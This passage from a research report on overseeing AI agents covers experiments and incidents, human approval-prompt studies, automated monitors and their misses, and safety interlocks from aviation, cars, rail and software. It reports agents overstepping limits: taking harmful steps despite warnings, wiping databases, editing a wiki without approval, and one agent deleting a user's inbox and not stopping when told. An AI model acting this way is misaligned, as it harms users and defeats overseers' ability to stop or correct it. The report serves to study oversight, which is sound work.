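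Other agents sometimes took the harmful step despite a clear warning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 22 of its 49 harmful runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 15 of 49. More warnings would do little in those situations. A company using either model would need a model that acts on warnings, or software that blocks the harmful step.

### Simulations and small samples

Claude Sonnet 4.6 took part in several of these experiments, with very different results.

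| Experiment | Runs with harm or overreach |
|---|---:|
| Wang and colleagues, without the hazard | 1% |
| Qu and colleagues, in OpenHands | 1% |
| Wang and colleagues, with the hazard | 19% |
| Qu and colleagues, in Claude Code | 28% |
| Caldwell and colleagues, with only a forbidden route to the goal | 66% |

These figures don't measure how often the model does harm in ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues chose situations that had already led to an incident, and Caldwell and colleagues left the model no honest way to succeed. The experiments are much more useful for finding what changes the harm rate than for estimating it in practice.

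Most of the replications ran only three times per model, which is too few to show much about any one situation. GPT-5.6-luna edited a wiki without approval in 1 of 3 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from 6% to 79%. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test 30 times, it did so in 12, which narrows the range to 25–58%. In 60 further runs of the Replit replication, GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the database, although the five models together had done so about half the time. The totals across many replications are more reliable than any single result.

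A simulation may also differ from the incident it copies. To check this, Wang and colleagues had another model rebuild 11 of the incidents from their records alone. The overall rate of harm was similar, at 11 of 30 runs in the new versions and 11 of 33 in the originals. But the two versions gave the same result, harm or no harm, for only 6 of the 11 incidents. The similar overall rates support the general finding that ordinary hazards lead agents to cause harm, but the mismatches weaken any claim about what caused a particular incident.

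Commercial products gave similar results to the simplified software in most of the experiments. Wang and colleagues ran ten of the replications in OpenAI's Codex and in Claude Code, with approval prompts switched off. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 runs, all in the iCloud case, while the same models in the simplified software caused harm in 3 and 4 of 30. The models may still have behaved differently because they recognised that they were being tested. Caldwell and colleagues note that their hidden codes look like those in hacking competitions, which could make an agent more careful than with a real client, or more willing to break the rules because it takes the task for a game.

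## How well human supervisors catch errors

Real supervisors get tired and distracted, unlike the simulated users in Wang and colleagues' tests. Psychologists and software companies have measured how many errors they miss. Adding a supervisor is a strong remedy for unchecked action if supervisors catch most errors, but if they catch few, the system still acts unchecked even with a person in charge.

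### Why supervisors miss errors

People tend to pay less attention to a machine that seems dependable. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated this in 1993 with a simple flight simulator, which 40 people used for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched the engine gauges and dealt with faults. Participants were supposed to notice any faults the software missed. For some people, the software caught a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or about 56%, while for others it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. People caught 82% of the missed faults when the software's reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

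In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and under either arrangement they efficiently caught the faults the software missed. So participants in the main experiment missed faults because they were also attending to other work, which is reasonable when the software rarely needs help. A programmer who answers email while an agent runs is in much the same position.

Studies of partly automated cars are less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, report that some earlier studies recorded many more glances away from the road, but some also found that supervising the car took about as much mental effort as driving it.

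Automation bias can mislead a supervisor who is paying attention. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight with instruments that were always correct. Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65% of the time.

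Supervisors also lose track of a task they no longer perform. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with an expert system that sometimes only advised and sometimes decided by itself. After the system failed, people who had used full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. These effects were smaller for people who had used intermediate levels of automation.

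Skill can also fade, as Bainbridge predicted. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues covered colonoscopies that doctors in Polish hospitals performed without AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of these patients before the hospitals introduced an AI aid for other examinations, and in 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

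### More automation and worse recovery

Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on this problem in 2014. They ranked the set-ups within each experiment by degree of automation, starting with manual work. A set-up ranked higher if the machine left the person less say, or if it covered later stages of the task, which run from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely performance followed the ranking. Ignoring ties,

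τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means that every increase in automation improved performance, and −1 means that every increase made it worse.

| Outcome | Average τ |
|---|---:|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and the person took over | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

When an experiment compared two set-ups, the more automated one gave better routine results about three times in four and worse recovery about two times in three. Damage seemed most likely where the machine moved from analysing information to choosing actions. AI agents choose their own steps, so they are well past that point.

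The recovery figure is the weaker one because it rests on nine experiments and a one-tailed test (p = 0.03). It also describes complete breakdowns, which are easier to notice than an agent's single wrong file path. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss these 18 experiments, doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. Like Perrow, they think simple and complex systems differ in kind. Because breakdowns are rare, a set-up with poor recovery may still do less harm overall.

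### Whether a person and an AI beat the better of the two

Many organisations assume that a person working with an AI will do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested this with 370 results from 106 experiments. In October 2026 the same researchers published a second analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, with 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Both use Hedges' g, which, apart from a small-sample correction, is

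g = (mean score of the combination − mean score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

| Comparison | 2024, mostly older AI | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Combination against the better of person or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI outscored about 70% of people without it. But on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The newer estimate of this loss looks larger, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to −0.18, so the loss may not have changed.

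In the 2024 analysis, a person and an AI working together did better than either alone when the person was the more accurate of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Pairs also did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something than on tasks that required a decision, where they did worse than the better partner alone. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly in 81% of images and an AI in 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and an AI 73%, and together they managed 69%. A likely explanation is that people who know a subject can tell when to overrule the AI, while people who don't will overrule it at the wrong moments.

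As machines improve, human involvement lowers average performance on more tasks, which is a problem for human oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in the newer studies where people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. They treat the benefit of dividing work as a hypothesis, since those studies may have differed in other ways too.

Neither analysis measures oversight directly. Most of the experiments measure average performance, but a supervisor who slightly lowers the average might still be worth having if they stop the rare error that would destroy a database. Picking the better performer after seeing both scores also slightly overstates how good that performer is, because chance partly determines which one scores higher. In the 2026 analysis, only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents searched for the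 papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage.

### What users do with approval prompts

Makers of coding agents can see how people supervise the agents in ordinary work, because their products record users' answers to approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

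An acceptance rate says little by itself about how many errors users catch. The share of requests that a user accepts is

accepted = 1 − [q × c + (1 − q) × r]

where q is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests that the user refuses, and r the share of harmless ones refused. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful. A user who refuses every harmful request and 2% of the harmless ones accepts 97%. So does a user who refuses no harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones.

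Other evidence suggests that many users are closer to the second case. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% even among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve in this way (70%) than those who had not (43%). This may be because heavy users both hear more and approve more, although the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for use. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. The sample is not representative, and developers reported their own habits.

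In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. According to the study, repeated approvals should not be read as growing trust, since they may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

People who find permission prompts too frequent can also switch them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code start with permission checks bypassed. Many other users have written standing permissions so broad that an agent can run almost anything.

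People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions and found that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. The Decoder summarised this as experienced users granting more freedom without intervening much more often.

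Experienced users may stop approving actions in advance and instead watch the agent and step in. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they work this way. They stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%), and only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command. A rise in interruptions may therefore mean that people are steering the work more closely rather than catching more dangerous actions.

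### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic paid for a study of how often people refuse a harmful request, in which 1,053 professional testers used Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

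Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check that it sells. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Even so, the result is hard to dismiss, because the commands were obviously dangerous and the decline over a session resembles what Parasuraman and colleagues saw in the flight simulator.

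The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People refused only 6 of the 116 that it let through, or about 5%. Adding human review would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been independent of the software's, so the commands that the software missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

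These reviewers were not careful, but the software also misses dangerous actions. In Anthropic's earlier account, the automated check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users know what they meant by "clean up the PR", so they can still help if they read the prompt.

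### Speed, volume and hidden effects

Even a careful supervisor can be too slow to stop an error. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Watching and stepping in does not work as a check when an action is this fast and cannot be undone.

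Approval in advance avoids that problem but takes time. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people typically needed 16 seconds to judge a request with an ordinary prompt, and 33 to 39 seconds when they also saw the evidence needed to judge it well. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests a day from one agent would take its supervisor nearly two hours. Reviewing the finished work also takes time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents produce.

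Some requests also look harmless because the prompt shows a command but not its effects. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent asks to build a project, which is a routine step. One of the project's packages is malicious and copies the user's private login key during the build. Neither the user nor the agent can see this from the command. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so even a person who reads the prompt carefully will approve the request.

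Software that monitors agents may become less able to catch the errors that human supervisors miss. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Fewer decisions, second reviewers, training and better displays

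Defenders of human oversight can reply that these results show only that people do badly when they watch for something that almost never happens or answer a stream of near-identical questions. Laws increasingly require human oversight, so it matters whether a better-designed job produces better results. Anthropic's figures suggest it might. Users who accept 97% of approval prompts reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work, so people evidently do read some of what an agent shows them. But a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous, so the 39% does not show that reviewing plans prevents harm.

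The obvious improvement is to ask supervisors less often. Yan tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

| Arrangement | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| The user approves every action | 18 | 60% |
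| Software lets routine actions through | 10 | 54% |
| The user's own standing rules decide | 10.9 | 40% |

People who saw fewer prompts did not make better decisions. In the second group, 7 of the 10 prompts concerned an unrequested action, compared with 7 of 18 in the first, yet people approved slightly more of the unrequested actions. In the third group, participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action and chose "ask" 81% of the time. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Setting rules may have made them feel already protected, though this cannot be confirmed from the study. Some later recruits also went only into this group instead of being assigned at random.

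The 60% figure also slightly understates how well the supervisors did. One of the seven unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of the people who saw every prompt allowed it, probably because they welcomed it. They blocked 68% of the other unrequested actions. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires, so there was little fatigue that fewer prompts could reduce. The experiment is evidence that cutting prompts does not by itself improve judgement, but it is weak evidence about the effect over a whole working day.

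Asking supervisors to make fewer decisions can work if the saved attention goes to the cases that need it. A Swedish breast-screening trial, published by Veronica Hernström and colleagues in 2025, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two methods. Either two radiologists read every scan, or software scored the scans, sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, with 44% less reading and almost the same rate of false alarms. The trial does not show how much of the benefit came from allocating attention and how much came from the marks on the scans. The radiologists were also experts doing the work themselves, which differs from approving a machine's requests.

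A second reviewer may help little if both reviewers rely on the same machine. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues repeated their flight experiment with two-person crews. The crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automated aid failed to announce, and as likely to follow its wrong advice. To provide a stronger check, the second reviewer would need to have different information or reach a judgement before seeing the first reviewer's.

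In the same experiment, warning people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed events the aid had not announced. Practice with failures may do more than warnings. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with a computer that diagnosed faults, and let some of them experience wrong diagnoses during training. Those people later checked the computer's advice more thoroughly. This fits Bainbridge's advice to use simulators, but the sample was small and nobody knows how long the effect would last without further practice.

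Among ways to help people supervise AI agents, better displays have the most direct evidence. Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers one of four displays and 12 requests to judge, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
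| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last display showed that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. The display did not label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to check the action against the user's instructions.

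Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the consequence added a further gain of about 8 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so this gain may be due to chance. The fuller displays also made reviewers refuse legitimate requests slightly more often and rate the work as considerably more demanding. The survey by Wu and colleagues also suggests that more information helps, since developers who looked at a list of an agent's changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live systems without checking them.

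The experiment overstates how well all four displays would work in practice, because half of the requests were unsafe and reviewers had good reason to stay alert. A real user may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one. Nobody has yet tested whether a display that clearly states the consequences would still hold a reviewer's attention after 50 routine prompts. That display also depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, the software detected 89% of the steps that broke the user's instructions, and a reviewer would have seen no warning about the other 11%.

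## What happened when technical safeguards were added

Human supervisors miss many errors, so regulators and companies also use devices that act without waiting for approval. Some warn or overrule a person, such as a pilot or a driver, and others limit a machine. Comparing accidents before and after a device is introduced, or between vehicles with and without it, comes close to a real-world test of oversight, because the check changes while the actor stays much the same. Other things usually change too, so the size of the effect is often less certain than its direction.

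### Terrain warnings in aircraft

Crews sometimes fly a working aircraft into a hillside or the sea without realising it, which the industry calls controlled flight into terrain. US airliners have had to carry a ground proximity warning system since 1974. The original version senses only the ground directly below, so it warns late when the ground ahead rises steeply. In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, about 12 seconds after its warning began, and 159 people died. An enhanced system compares the aircraft's position with a digital terrain map, so it can detect high ground ahead.

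Two studies for the FAA found that the enhanced system could have prevented 95% to 100% of the accidents they analysed, and the agency required it on most US turbine aeroplanes by March 2005. Potter (2006) reported in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* that no US-registered aeroplane fitted with it had crashed in this way. In 2007, the pilots' association AOPA noted that such accidents were still happening elsewhere in the world to aircraft without it.

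Estimates of the overall effect vary. NBAA (2026), a US trade association for business aviation, credits the technology with a 98% fall in these accidents among airlines over two decades. A 2020 Airbus study that NBAA also cites found an 89% fall, from 0.18 per million flight hours in 1999 to 0.02.

Neither figure measures the effect of the warnings alone. According to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), the rate of fatal terrain accidents was 87% lower in the third generation of jets than in the second, but the newer jets also had electronic displays and better navigation, and training and regulation improved over the same decades. The third generation entered service in 1980, well before warning systems could warn of terrain ahead. Comparing aircraft with and without the enhanced warning system in the same years gives better evidence, although airlines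 that bought it early may have been more careful in other ways.

The perfect record did not last. In August 2013 a UPS cargo jet with the enhanced system hit trees short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, and both pilots died. The system warned about the rate of descent at roughly 250 feet, but its "too low" alert came only after the aircraft had touched the trees. IATA's *CFIT* (2016), which covers this and eight other accidents, found no evidence that any fitted warning system had malfunctioned, but some crews responded late or too weakly. Designers also have to make the system less sensitive near runways, where aircraft have to approach the ground. One aircraft in the study hit the sea close to a runway without triggering any alert. In 2026 the leader of NBAA's project on these accidents said the main remaining limitation was how crews respond to warnings.

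### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

A warning cannot help a fighter pilot who has lost consciousness in a tight turn. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011) argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that any further large reduction in crashes would require a system that takes control, flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot.

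An automatic ground collision avoidance system for fighter jets predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with terrain data. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. It acts only at the last instant, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and an earlier intervention would interfere with them. The pilot can override it.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because the two pages date from different times. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, but there is little doubt in some cases, such as that of a student pilot who was unconscious and heading for the ground when the system began to pull up.

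AFRL, one of the system's developers, also states that terrain collisions account for 75% of F-16 fatalities and projects that the system can prevent 98% of them. Crash rates per flying hour with and without the system would be stronger evidence.

### Automatic braking in cars

Crash data from cars allow a more precise comparison between systems that only warn drivers and systems that also brake. PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US road safety regulator, links police crash reports to records of the equipment in each car. Using these data, Aukema, Berman and colleagues report in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that collision warnings alone cut rear-end crashes by 16%, while warnings with automatic braking cut them by 49%.

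PARTS does not know how far each car was driven. It estimates this from how often other drivers ran into the back of the car, which automatic braking should not affect much. Before any adjustment, the calculation is

reduction = 1 − (A / B) / (C / D)

A is the number of cars with automatic braking that hit the vehicle in front, and B is the number that another vehicle hit from behind. C and D are the same counts for cars without automatic braking. With the counts in PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), this gives

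1 − (115,248 / 364,432) / (467,649 / 618,350) = 58%

Newer cars crash less for other reasons too. After PARTS adjusted for the car's age, the driver, the weather and similar factors, the estimate fell to 49%.

This method overstates the benefit if automatic braking leads to more cars being hit from behind. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2017 that cars with automatic braking were hit from behind 20% more often. If the same were true of the cars PARTS studied, the 49% reduction would shrink to about 39%. But Cicchino's study avoided this problem because it measured exposure by how long each car had been insured, and it still found that automatic braking halved the number of cars that ran into the one in front.

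Authority to brake helps only if the car can recognise the hazard. Automatic braking reduced crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by 26% before adjustment, but only 9% after it. Lane departure warnings had no significant effect, and adding automatic steering prevented only about 5% of crashes in which a single car left the road. Braking systems have also improved, preventing 46% of rear-end crashes in models from 2015 to 2017 and 52% in models from 2021 to 2023, so capability mattered as well as authority.

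PARTS's later analysis, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), found that automatic braking cut fatal or serious rear-end crashes by 42%. The data in both PARTS studies didn't show whether drivers had switched the system off. If some had, braking that was always on might prevent more crashes than these figures suggest.

### Positive train control

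In positive train control, an onboard computer compares a train's position and speed with signals and speed limits, and applies the brakes if the driver does not slow down in time. Congress required it in 2008, after a train driver who had been texting ran a red signal near Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. By the end of 2020, railways had it working on all of the roughly 57,500 route miles the law covered.

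The benefit of positive train control is hard to measure because the accidents it prevents were already rare. The NTSB has listed more than 150 accidents since 1969 that it could have prevented, which killed about 300 people. That is roughly three accidents and six deaths a year, so even a perfect system would have to run for several years before the statistics showed a clear drop.

Individual accidents provide better evidence. In December 2017 a passenger train near DuPont, Washington, entered a 30 mph curve at 78 mph and derailed, killing three people. Positive train control, a system whose main purposes include preventing this kind of overspeeding, was not yet operating there.

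Even a check that works very well can be a poor way to reduce total deaths. In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the system would cost about twenty times as much as its safety benefits were worth. It also does not prevent most collisions at level crossings or with people on the track, which cause the great majority of deaths on US railways.

### Limits on trading

Programs place most orders, so trading limits restrict machines as well as people. On 6 May 2010, while one automated program was selling about $4.1 billion of share index futures, prices fell several per cent within minutes. The Chicago exchange's software then paused trading in those futures for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover, according to the official US report. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but buyers might have returned without it. Exchanges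 later cancelled more than 20,000 share trades at extreme prices, a remedy rarely available for physical accidents.

A halt can also make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before it begins. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused the market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the rule. US exchanges leave a wider gap between limits, pausing at 7% and again at 13%. In March 2020, the US market hit the first limit on four days but did not reach the second. Different market conditions may explain part of the contrast.

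Limits on single orders work best when nobody can override them. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. For the rest, the trader saw only a pop-up list of warnings and could override them without reading them all. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A limit that blocked the entire order would have prevented the sale, whatever the cause of the mistake.

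### Dose limits in infusion pumps

Hospital infusion pumps have the same two kinds of limit. A "smart" pump compares the dose a nurse enters with a library of normal doses. The nurse can override a soft limit but not a hard one.

Jeffrey Rothschild and colleagues tested smart infusion pumps in a controlled trial of 744 heart surgery admissions, published in 2005. Serious medication errors did not fall significantly when the pumps' warnings were switched on. Nurses bypassed the drug library for about a quarter of infusions and often overrode the alerts. The trial is therefore better evidence about checks that staff can avoid than about dose limits in general. Kumiko Ohashi and colleagues concluded in a 2014 review that smart pumps reduce programming errors but do not eliminate them, and that hard limits stop more errors than soft ones.

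Hospitals cannot make every dose limit hard, meaning impossible to override, because some patients need unusual doses and stopping a drug that maintains blood pressure can kill. Even a hard limit would not detect a normal dose given to the wrong patient.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs with very high authority inside Windows, so that attackers cannot easily disable it. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a small file that the software would use to recognise a new kind of attack. The file used 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing value.

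Earlier files of this type had not used the 21st value, so they had caused no trouble. The program that checked new files also had an error, and it approved the faulty one. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. Most of these computers crashed again while starting and could not download the correction, so staff had to delete the file by hand, often one machine at a time.

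CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of its main program, but not the detection files, which went to everyone at once. In a staged release, CrowdStrike would have sent the file to a small group of computers first and waited to see whether they kept working. If that group had been 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike could have limited the damage this way without foreseeing the missing value, by noticing that computers had stopped responding.

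Afterwards the company corrected the checking program, added a safeguard against reading a missing value and tested files more thoroughly. It also began releasing detection files in stages and let customers decide when to receive them. The changes to the software and testing prevent this error or similar ones, while staged release limits the damage from other kinds of error. However, computers that wait for a detection file remain exposed to the attack it is meant to detect.

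Staged release protects a system only if it covers everything that can alter the system's behaviour, including data. In June 2025 a fault in new code disrupted many of Google's cloud services. Google had released the code region by region, but the fault had no effect until a later change to policy data triggered it, and that change reached every region within seconds.

### Designs for errors that nobody foresaw

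An alarm for a known fault or a filter that blocks listed commands works only against failures its designer anticipated. Four broader designs limit the effects of an error, whatever its cause.

| Design | How it limits harm | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: an actor gets only the access its task needs | An error cannot reach anything else. | The actor misuses access that it does need. |
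| Reversible actions: the earlier state stays available | Someone can undo the error. | Nobody notices in time, or the error also disables the means of recovery. |
| Rate limits and staged release | Only a small part of the harm occurs before someone can react. | One action does all the damage, or the damage appears late. |
| Independent shutdown: a separate device stops the process at a set limit | The device does not rely on the actor's judgement. | The error does not affect what the device measures, or stopping is itself dangerous. |

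Least privilege is the only one of the four safeguards that works without a person or program detecting the error. A program without credentials for a live database cannot delete it, however strange its reasoning. But CrowdStrike's software needed deep access to work, so least privilege could not have eliminated the risk.

A rate limit is useful because it turns the time people need to react into a maximum loss:

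maximum loss = actions allowed per hour × hours until someone intervenes × largest loss per action

If an agent may delete 20 files an hour and its owner notices after two hours, it can destroy at most 40 files. The amount each action can destroy matters as much as the number of actions allowed per hour. The agent at PocketOS deleted a whole database volume in a single action, so a limit on the number of deletions would not have prevented the loss.

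Independent shutdown systems can work even in situations their designers never considered. In 2017 attackers broke into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. While they were altering the software, the controllers detected an inconsistency and shut down part of the plant. But the attackers had reached the controllers over the plant's network, so the shutdown system was less independent than it should have been.

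A device that rarely operates can also fail unnoticed. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck, and a separate switch that should have stopped the filling did not work. Staff had not fitted the padlock that held the switch's lever in the working position, because they did not know the padlock was essential. The tank overflowed, and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people.

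### False trips, silenced alarms and added complexity

Safeguards that act automatically can act when they shouldn't. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Daimler trucks whose automatic brakes may respond to obstacles that are not there. The agency reviewed 347 reports, including 24 that involved a crash and one a death. Daimler said most false activations were brief and slowed the truck by about 5 mph. NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* (May 2026) linked four rear-end crashes to a similar problem.

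These numbers look small compared with a halving of front-to-rear crashes, but they probably leave out many cases, because a driver who runs into a car that braked suddenly may never learn why it braked. The 20% increase Cicchino found suggests that automatic braking causes more crashes than these numbers show, although some of those cars must have braked for a real hazard. If hitting another car and being hit are about equally common, automatic braking still prevents more crashes than it causes.

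Frequent false alarms can lead people to switch a safeguard off. In October 2016 a small airliner hit a mountain near Togiak, Alaska, killing all three people on board. Its operator allowed flights as low as 500 feet above the ground, but the terrain warning system sounded below 700 feet. NTSB's *Crash of Ravn Connect Flight 3153* describes a simulation in which the system sounded for most of the flight, and concludes that the pilots had probably silenced it. Aviation Week's *The Need For Terrain Warning Systems* describes other Alaskan crashes with silenced warnings.

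The pilots' choice was understandable, since an alarm that sounds throughout a normal flight carries no information. The NTSB recommended that a silenced system not stay silent indefinitely. That would help pilots who forget to switch it back on, but the alarm would still sound on ordinary flights. The board also asked the FAA to find ways to reduce unnecessary alerts for aircraft that regularly fly low.

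Occasionally a safeguard causes the accident it is meant to prevent. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators pressed the emergency shutdown button when the reactor was already unstable. The control rods had graphite sections at their lower ends, which briefly increased the reaction in the bottom of the core as the rods went in, and the reactor exploded. CrowdStrike's software was also a safeguard, and its wide authority allowed a small error to stop millions of computers. Each added safeguard is another component that can act on the system, so someone has to consider what happens when it fails.

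### What the successful safeguards have in common

The safeguards with the best records have a narrow task. Automatic ground collision avoidance only steers an aircraft away from the ground, and positive train control only slows or stops a train. Designers can make a machine very reliable at one task and test it in most of the conditions it will meet. A safeguard can therefore be trusted to override a pilot or driver who is far more capable in general.

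These systems also have a clear safe state. A train can stop, a fighter can climb, and a computer can restore yesterday's file. Lane assistance has much smaller benefits and no equally simple response, since steering back into the lane may be wrong when the driver is avoiding something. Infusion pumps have a similar difficulty because stopping some drugs is dangerous.

A safeguard's trigger must not depend on the judgement or information that failed. The enhanced terrain warning uses a map and a satellite position, so it still works when the crew are wrong about where they are. MCAS, on the Boeing 737 MAX, also had a narrow task, but it relied on a single sensor. The collision avoidance systems over Überlingen were independent of the controller, and the interlock missing from the Therac-25 would have been independent of the software.

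These features are generalised from a few well-known safeguards, and nobody has tested them on a random sample. They also describe AI agents poorly. An agent that runs a company's servers has a broad task, and stopping it halfway through a change may leave the servers in a worse state than finishing the change or never starting it.

Designers can still apply the features to parts of an agent's work. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that operate networks and cloud services. It proposes matching each level of autonomy to a list of tools for reading, a list of tools for making changes, and a set of checks that the agent cannot bypass. For example, an agent might diagnose a slow service freely, but any fix would have to pass automatic tests and be applied to a few machines before the rest, and it would be rolled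 back if errors increased.

The tests on AI agents described earlier support this approach, since limits enforced by software worked better than instructions. But Bilal and colleagues found that the evidence is much stronger for agents that read and diagnose than for agents that change live systems. Much of the case for using staged release and rollback with agents that change live systems is still based on how well these safeguards have worked with ordinary software.

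## What laws and company rules require, and whether they reduce failures

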